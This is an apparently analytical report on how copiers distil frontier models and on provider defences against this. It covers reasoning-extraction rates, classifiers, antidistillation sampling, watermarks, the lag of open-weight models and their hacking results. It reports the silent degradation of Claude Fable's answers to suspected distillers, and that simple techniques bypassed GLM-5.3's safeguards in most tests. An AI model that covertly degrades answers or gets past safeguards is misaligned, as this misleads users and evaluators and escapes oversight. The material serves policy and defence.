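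In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 traces, twice the number used to train Qwen2.5-32B into a strong reasoner in the s1 experiment.

Real copiers might do much worse than this, because OpenAI would probably notice them long before they had made a million attempts. They might also do better, because the 0.2 percent is an average, and a copier who finds one method that works every time can keep using it.

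### Classifiers that look for extraction

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to screen requests for attempts to get at the protected reasoning. It runs on the company's main commercial models and has blocked several new kinds of attempt. Xu reports that the classifier nearly meets the standard of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons.

By Anthropic's measurement, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. That sounds negligible, but an agent may send hundreds of requests in the course of one task. If each of 200 requests had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one would be

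$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

In practice, errors are probably not independent. Most customers will never see one, but a developer whose software handles Claude's reasoning in an unusual way may see them constantly.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), this can include legitimate requests that Claude never answered. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, and accounts that keep trying also get tighter usage limits.

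A classifier of this kind can't detect copying when the copier asks an ordinary programming question and keeps the ordinary answer. The provider has to look at who is asking and how often to detect that.

### Checking accounts and spotting campaigns

In February, Anthropic said it had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, such as the repetitive prompts that had revealed the earlier campaigns. The company also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. Students, researchers and small companies now have to prove more before they get access.

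Detection has become fast. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they started. The accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, so an account closed after two hours would have delivered about two. Collecting 28.8 million exchanges at that rate would take more than 13 million accounts. A copier could compensate by sending requests much faster, but that would make the accounts easier to spot.

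Stopping copiers also costs the provider money, since copiers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing their traffic, which amounts to trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic admits that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, so it is doubtful that every competitor will follow its example.

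### How much data gets through

The 90 to 99 percent reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers reasoning tokens, not final answers. The company's opening statement refers more broadly to "data harvested", but Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the detailed claim, which is that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate also leaves out any copying campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

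According to Radar Digital, Anthropic also admits that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get past the full set of defences. The company says it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

The last column shows how large a reduction would be needed to leave fewer than 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. This assumes that the reduction holds and applies equally to every exchange in the campaigns Anthropic has described.

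| Campaign attributed to | Exchanges | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut | Cut needed to leave 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 | 76.5% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 93.8% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 2.88 million | 288,000 | 97.2% |

At 90 percent, the weak end of Anthropic's range, MiniMax would still have got 1.3 million exchanges, more than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. At 99 percent, it would have got 130,000, about a sixth of DeepSeek's number but almost twice the 70,000 conversations used to train Vicuna. The difference between 90 and 99 percent therefore matters much more than it seems to, and Anthropic's estimate is too broad to show which figure is closer.

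These totals are only roughly comparable. A ShareGPT conversation may contain several exchanges, and each of DeepSeek's examples is a complete answer that the company selected. An exchange with an agent may be a single step in a long task. If a typical task took 50 exchanges, 130,000 exchanges would cover 2,600 tasks. The reduction is in reasoning tokens, so a copier might lose nearly all of the reasoning but keep most of the answers.

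Counting tokens instead gives a similar range. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that the two largest campaigns disclosed in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. A cut of 90 to 99 percent would leave 1.5 to 40 billion. Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, was fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens, in the middle of that range.

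Lambert warns that quantity is a crude measure. Answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and fitting them into a developer's existing training takes work. But s1 needed only 1,000 traces.

Losing 99 percent of the reasoning would seriously set back a company that wants to match Claude in everything, but the remaining 1 percent might still be enough for a copier who wants only one skill, dangerous or not.

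### Altering answers so that they teach less

A provider could also leave its traces visible but make them bad training material. The best-known method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025), changes how the software picks each token, favouring tokens that are still likely under the teacher model but would harm a student model trained on them.

The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a substitute, called a proxy student. Let $p_\phi$ be the proxy's probabilities, $\phi$ its parameters, and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. Fine-tuning the proxy on a token $v$ moves its parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that makes $v$ more likely:

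$$\phi' = \phi + \eta\, \nabla \log p_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For a small step, the loss on the protected task changes by about $\eta\,\Delta(v)$, where

$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\phi) \cdot \nabla \log p_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive $\Delta(v)$ means that learning to write $v$ here makes the proxy worse at mathematics. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, the altered teacher draws each token with probability

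$$\tilde q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}.$$

The provider chooses the strength of the effect, $\lambda$. At zero, the teacher behaves normally. For example, it might continue with "so" 60 percent of the time and "thus" 40 percent. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 0.7 for "thus", the weight of "thus" roughly doubles and its probability rises to 57 percent. A token with almost no probability under $q$ stays unlikely unless its $\Delta$ is very large. This is meant to keep the teacher's answers good.

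Computing a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But $\Delta(v)$ is also the rate at which $\log p_\phi(v)$ changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction that raises its loss. The provider can therefore prepare a slightly damaged version of the proxy in advance and compare the two versions' probabilities:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\phi + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\phi)}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}.$$

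Each new token then takes two runs of a small model in addition to the usual run of the teacher.

Savani and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling at temperatures that left the teacher equally accurate. On both datasets, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse.

However, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a teacher switch languages in the middle of an English problem or write meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports loops of repeated words, and finds that a rival method, Defensive Output Generation, produces traces that change the subject abruptly. Such traces would be of little use to customers who want to check the model's work, and a copier could see at once that something was wrong. Both papers propose ways to keep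 altered traces fluent.

Rewriting the reasoning trace after the model has finished may inconvenience readers less. The method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets passages in which a model talks to itself. These passages convey little of the reasoning, but student models predict them poorly, so the passages have a large influence on training. The rewritten traces kept the original information, according to human judges and similarity measures, but were worse training data for student models of up to 32 billion parameters.

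All these methods protect against fine-tuning on traces, which is often only the first stage of a developer's training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether the protection survives a later stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that used antidistillation sampling at three strengths. They then gave the student reinforcement learning. The protection largely failed, which makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards the student's own correct attempts and so can undo bad habits it picked up from the traces.

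The models in that experiment were tiny, and in OpenAI's tests exact traces still had an advantage over summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Leaving information out of traces may therefore protect better than adding errors to them. But any developer able to collect millions of exchanges can also afford reinforcement learning, so altered traces are a weak defence against the copiers that worry providers most.

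### Should the customer know?

If a provider alters answers without disclosing it, neither copiers nor legitimate users can tell good data from bad. *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (AI Brief, 2026) reports that Anthropic had silently degraded Claude Fable 5's answers when its system suspected distillation. In June 2026, after the model's release, researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. For example, a safety tester might measure the degraded model and publish the result as Fable's.

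The policy may also have reached well beyond copying. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's documentation on limiting Claude's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for initial training. Someone can ask for help with such work without training a model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic apologised and now openly sends suspect requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Both honest researchers and copiers can see which model replied. Copiers can discard those answers or keep them, since Opus 4.8 is a good model to train on. A student model trained on its full traces scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

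### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark may reveal copying afterwards, but it doesn't prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, differently at each position in the text, and makes its model favour one half too slightly for readers to notice. Another model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the same bias, which the provider can look for in that model's output.

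An unmarked model should choose from the favoured half about 50 percent of the time. If $g$ of $n$ tokens come from that half, and the choices are roughly independent, the number of standard deviations above chance is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

Suppose a student chooses tokens from the favoured half 51 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, that gives a $z$ of 0.6, which is consistent with chance. Over 100,000 tokens, $z$ is 6.3, which chance can't plausibly explain. The provider can easily generate that much text if the student's weights are public.

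Watermarks work least well on code and mathematics, which interest copiers most. A line of code or a step in a calculation often has only one correct continuation, so the model has little freedom to favour one half of the vocabulary. Copiers can also weaken the pattern by rewording the answers before training, and the joint advisory of September 2026 lists checks for tampered answers among their methods.

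A fingerprint is a more specific sign, such as a peculiar answer that a provider trains its model to give to certain unusual prompts. If another model gives the same answer, it probably learned it from the first. But a student learns only from the exchanges its developer collected, and a copier who never sends the unusual prompts will never collect the answers. The provider therefore has to attach the fingerprint to requests that copiers are likely to make, where honest customers will come across it too. (The "behavioral fingerprinting" that Anthropic mentions is something else, a way to recognise suspicious patterns in customers' requests.)

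Even a clear match shows only that a provider's text reached the student model, not how the developer got it. A match could support other evidence in a lawsuit or a sanctions case, but it would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

### Routes that no single provider can close

Developers can still train on other people's conversations, as the Vicuna team did. They can get these from public websites or from resellers, who could keep and sell copies of their customers' conversations. A provider that shuts down a reseller stops the supply of new conversations but can't retrieve the old ones. The provider's best protection is to keep the model's full reasoning traces hidden, so that conversations collected this way contain at most summaries of the reasoning.

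Copiers can also move to a provider with weaker defences. Anthropic says this could undo its efforts, and it has published its methods partly to persuade other companies to adopt them. It also shares technical signs of copying campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies. On the day in February that Anthropic made its first accusations, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief intended to help companies and governments develop safeguards.

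A copier may lose little by switching to another teacher model, since the strongest model was not the best teacher in the OpenThoughts experiments. If a skill can be learned from several models, the least protected one determines how hard the skill is to copy.

Open-weight models used as teachers have no such protection, and they can pass on what their developers took from closed models. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models. If a developer releases the weights of a model trained this way, Anthropic's classifiers and account checks cannot detect anyone who copies the skills from that model.

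## Late 2026: how far open-weight models trail

Anthropic's defences may slow people who copy Claude, but controls on a closed model stop mattering once an open-weight model can do the same things, however its developer achieved that. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly two to ten months behind closed models, depending on the test and how the gap was calculated. How much of their progress came from distillation is much less certain.

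### Turning scores into months

Tests from 2024 are too easy for the models of 2026, so researchers often have to compare models that never took the same tests. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger solves it ten times out of eleven. Chatbot Arena's ratings use the same formula, but with a rival model's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

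Researchers convert points into time by looking up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index also uses item response theory, according to the company's page comparing open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro still led the open models on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

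The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight leader comes out and then grows by a day each day until the next one. Raschka found release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no clear trend.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averages open-weight models' lag over every day in a period so that the result doesn't depend on release days. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

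Small errors in the scores can change such figures a lot. Suppose one closed model scores 150 in January, the next scores 155 in July, and an open model comes out in September. If the open model scores 151, it is two months behind, because closed models first reached that level in July. If it scores 149, it is eight months behind. Real scores are uncertain by much more than two points. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, released in April, ran from 148 to 159, wide enough to include the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

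Epoch therefore treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, meaning that the open model comes out ahead in fewer than 5 percent of the estimates Epoch gets by resampling the test results. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months rather than four. Reports that give different lags may therefore be using the same data.

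The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag is shorter than eight and a half months, because for an open model at GPT-5's level, Epoch starts counting when a clearly better closed model appeared, not when GPT-5 came out.

CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch's stricter one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

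All these methods measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. If a laboratory first uses a model privately for several months, the open models are that many more months behind what the laboratory can actually do.

### Public tests, unseen tests and long tasks

Open-weight models look closest to the frontier on tests that their developers can study in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked even closer on the 35 tests that the company chose to publish. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

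CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. ExploitBench, which CAISI also gave to Kimi K3, tests a model on attacks against the Chrome browser.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97.8 | 98.7 |
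| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7 | 78.0 |

GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified and five times as high on PortBench. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

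One explanation is that developers of open models tune them harder for public benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this plausible and says its own figure may be too low as a result. But such tuning can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public. ExploitBench and PortBench both involve long tasks, and the mathematics test is so easy for current models that it barely separates them.

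Other unfamiliar work gives the same impression. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met the institute's standards. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

Evidence on long tasks is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months, and open models reached a given length about 4.4 months later. At any moment, closed models could therefore handle tasks

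$$2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$$

times as long. If the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about seven. Mozilla is a champion of open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The British AI Security Institute found a longer lag on its long hacking tasks than on its short ones.

### Cyberattacks

Among dangerous capabilities, the lag is best measured for hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

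AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours an explanation closer to the second in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

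Since then, an open-weight model has matched a milestone that closed models first reached in April 2026. Skila AI's *Frontier AI Can't Hack Corporate Networks?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, in July, in one of ten. With so few attempts, the difference in success rates could be chance. GLM-5.2, only a month older than K3, had reached step 11 on average in NIST's comparison, six steps short of K3.

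However, TechInformed reports that four closed models had completed the attack before K3 did, and that the best two had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, far below the 76 percent that The Decoder reports for the leading American models.

A success rate of one in ten is a small obstacle for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6. Repeated failures would be riskier on a real network, where defenders might notice them, than on the simulated one, which has no defenders.

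In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which came closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it had this ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the researchers' simulated tests.

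The two models may still differ considerably in skill. On Epoch's index for hacking, GLM-5.3 scored 160, Mythos Preview 165, and the best closed models of October 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* converts GLM-5.3's score into a lag of six to seven months, including the roughly two months since GLM-5.3's release. Some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests. The scores also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test.

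GLM-5.3 is already good enough to do damage. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for an open model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had the model study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 per version. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Better closed models protect those users only if somebody uses them to close the holes before attackers exploit them.

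These figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other dangerous capabilities. A model four months behind at hacking could be much further behind at planning laboratory work.

### The case that distillation is central

The US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI development, and Anthropic argues that it accounts for much of the Chinese laboratories' progress. Both rely heavily on the scale of the campaigns, which together involved some 45 million exchanges with Claude alone. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, presents the same figures alongside the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch's index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to its October 2026 report. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in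 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

The timing fits the argument poorly, because the US agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, when most of the gap had already closed. SemiAnalysis, which rescales scores so that the best result of each period is 100, gives DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 a score of 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. After January 2025, while the campaigns were supposedly under way, the gap on Epoch's index grew again to about 9 points. It might have grown more without the campaigns, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. SCSP itself says that convergence does not establish causation and that Chinese engineers made real advances.

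A better argument starts from computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch also estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, about eleven times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower.

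Chinese companies must have made up for most of that difference, and three possible explanations are better ideas, methods adopted from elsewhere, and training on a rival's answers. Epoch AI finds the third most convincing because such training mostly helps whoever is behind. American laboratories have more compute for testing ideas and can pay more for talent. They can also adopt methods developed elsewhere, and more easily when the other side publishes its work.

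The size of the benefit is a guess. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, they did as well on GPQA as models pre-trained with several times as much compute, and as well on mathematics as models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more. Olmo 3, which used distillation among other methods, beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Copying R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. From this "patchy" evidence, Epoch infers that distillation makes training several times more efficient but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If it made training four times more efficient, for example, closing that gap would require a further 2.5-fold gain from elsewhere.

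### The case that distillation is secondary

Nathan Lambert thinks distillation contributes less than it used to, now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In Interconnects, he points out that most of the computing power for that training goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero in 2025 that a strong base model could learn to reason without training on another model's reasoning.

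Release dates also weaken the claim that the latest open-weight models owe their strength to training on the latest closed models. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week later, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on either, though the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Lambert's argument is very strong for GLM-5.2 but weaker for K3, because Moonshot had five weeks and fine-tuning can be quick. The dates also don't rule out that either model was trained on answers from earlier Claude models.

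In Interconnects, Lambert attributes K3's strength to a laboratory scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and model architecture. DeepSeek also developed its own methods, including the reinforcement learning formula used for R1.

In Interconnected, the technology writer Kevin Xu argues that losing access to American models would set Chinese laboratories back only temporarily. He describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. American laboratories pay specialist companies millions of dollars for worked examples by engineers and consultants, and China has no comparable industry. One Chinese team told him it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. But Xu thinks such an industry would soon develop if there were demand for it.

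He also expected the setback to mainly affect independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, because laboratories inside large technology companies have data from their other businesses. At the time, Anthropic had accused only independents. Its later accusation against Alibaba, the largest of all, suggests that companies with plenty of business data still want Claude's answers.

Developers who train on other models' answers rely less and less on closed models. Lambert suspects that open-weight models may be easier to distil because developers can inspect and modify them. Distillation from closed models still matters, though, because an open model used as a teacher may itself have been trained on Claude's answers.

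Lambert and Epoch disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think distillation saves compute, and Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute". That saving may matter a great deal to a company that can't buy enough chips because of American export controls, even if the company could have produced the same data itself with more hardware. The evidence that distillation saves substantial compute is stronger than the evidence that Chinese progress depends on copying.

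### What could settle the question

Benchmark scores can't separate these causes, because the same companies copied answers, trained better base models and expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. Counting exchanges doesn't help much either, since nobody outside a company knows which answers it used or how its model would have turned out without them.

The cleanest test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Moonshot made a similar comparison when it removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training. A company accused of copying has little reason to publish such a comparison for Claude's answers, but an independent laboratory with enough compute could run the test on an open base model.

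Researchers could also look for independent progress in capabilities that a closed model's owner withheld. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai had little chance to collect its answers, yet GLM-5.3 could build similar exploits about four months later. This is not good evidence of independent progress, because Z.ai could have collected answers from GPT-5.5, a public model that came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored only 3 points below it on Epoch's hacking index.

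A third test is to see what happens after access is cut. Suppose Anthropic's new defences really do stop most extraction. Let $L$ be a company's average lag, and compare companies that relied heavily on Claude with companies that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{heavy users}} - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}.$$

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects all the companies equally, such as a sudden advance by the closed models. If distillation is central, the heavy users' lag should grow by several months more than the others'. If Xu is right, the heavy users should fall further behind for a release or two and then recover.

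The comparison works only if the heavy users can't switch to another provider, to resellers' stored conversations or to an open-weight teacher. Any effect would also take time to appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, and its lag was shorter than K3's at release, but Moonshot had probably collected most of the model's training data before the defences took effect. The models of 2027 should be more informative, although the American chip rule that took effect in November may slow some of the same companies regardless of the defences.

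## What misuse controls can still achieve

For hacking, API controls generally protect only until an open-weight copy appears, and open-weight models now follow closed ones within months. But software companies can use those months to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, and governments can use them to tighten checks on dangerous materials. The value of the controls depends on how long the delay is compared with the time defenders need.

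### How much a delay is worth

Suppose an open-weight model gains a dangerous capability $L$ months after the first closed model, and defenders need $D$ months from the same starting date to prepare. The number of months in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready is

$$E = \max(0,\; D - L).$$

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute puts $L$ at four to seven months for hacking. The Moody's study it covers measured part of $D$. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers had exploited and 107 days for flaws with no sign of exploitation.

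Someone has to find the flaw and write a patch before anyone can install it. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), its programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest models, reports that serious bugs found through the programme take two weeks to patch on average. If defenders find a flaw three months after the closed model comes out, $D$ is about 3 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 7 months. The table starts from that case and the shortest lag.

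| Case | Preparation (months) | Lag (months) | Exposed period (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Copying takes two months longer | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Users install patches twice as fast | 5.25 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Both | 5.25 | 6 | 0 |

In this example, slower copying and faster patching help about equally. Faster patching helps more if preparation takes much longer than copying, as Anthropic expected. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that defending the world's systems "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. If preparation took 24 months and the copying lag were four months, systems would be exposed for 20 months. Adding two months to the lag would reduce that to 18, while halving the preparation time would reduce it to 8.

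The formula treats preparation as all or nothing, so it leaves out some of the benefit of a short delay. Suppose defenders learn of a set of flaws on the first day and the share still unpatched halves every 107 days. About 45 percent would be unpatched after four months and 25 percent after seven, so three more months of lag would let defenders patch another fifth of the original flaws before attackers got the model. The steady rate is an assumption, and Moody's used data from February 2026, before the strongest hacking models existed.

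A longer lag helps mainly with flaws that attackers need a strong model to find. Attackers already exploit published flaws quickly, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Combined with the 87-day median for patching exploited flaws, these figures suggest that systems are typically exposed for about eleven weeks, whatever controls the API has. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In the experiment described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

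### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal to keep such capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner thinks this would fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability keeps falling. She compares it to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

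She does favour delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities by months or a few years, as companies do when they keep new models private. She also wants better forecasts, such as trials of how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. A good forecast lets defenders start before the closed model is even released. If they start $H$ months early, the exposed period becomes

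$$E = \max(0,\; D - H - L).$$

A two-month head start would cut the three months in the table's first row to one month. Slowing the copiers by two months would have the same effect.

Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, $L$ would be close to zero for the new ability, and defenders would have only what they had already prepared.

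### Labs that make copies and people who download them

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how capabilities spread from leading developers to others. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and leaders get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and to stay ahead as others acquire them, unless further improvement stops being useful.

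Their example of falling costs is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of about 3.8 times a year. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a developer with $1/k$ of the leader's budget can afford it after

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. At 3.8 times a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait 21 months. If training on the leader's answers made its own training four times as efficient, it would wait only eight. Costs for language models fall at a different rate, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how distillation can shorten the lag without helping the leader.

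An individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget would wait about seven years to train such a model. But if the laboratory publishes its weights after eight months, the individual can have the model the same day. A lone criminal needs only a machine that can run the copy, owned or rented, and not the skill, money or false accounts that went into making it. Controls that work on either the laboratory or the criminal may therefore do nothing about the other.

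| Control | Effect on a laboratory making a copy | Effect on someone who downloads the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the strongest model | Denies it that model's answers | None |
| Verifying users' identity | Makes false accounts harder to open | None |
| Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the teacher | Denies it that knowledge | Helps only if the copy lacks the knowledge too |
| Rules for releasing weights | Can delay or stop publication | Leaves nothing to download, if all capable laboratories comply |
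| Limits on chips | Slows training | Very little |
| Patching and DNA screening | None | Makes the attack itself harder |

### Withholding the strongest models

Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. These were at first eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

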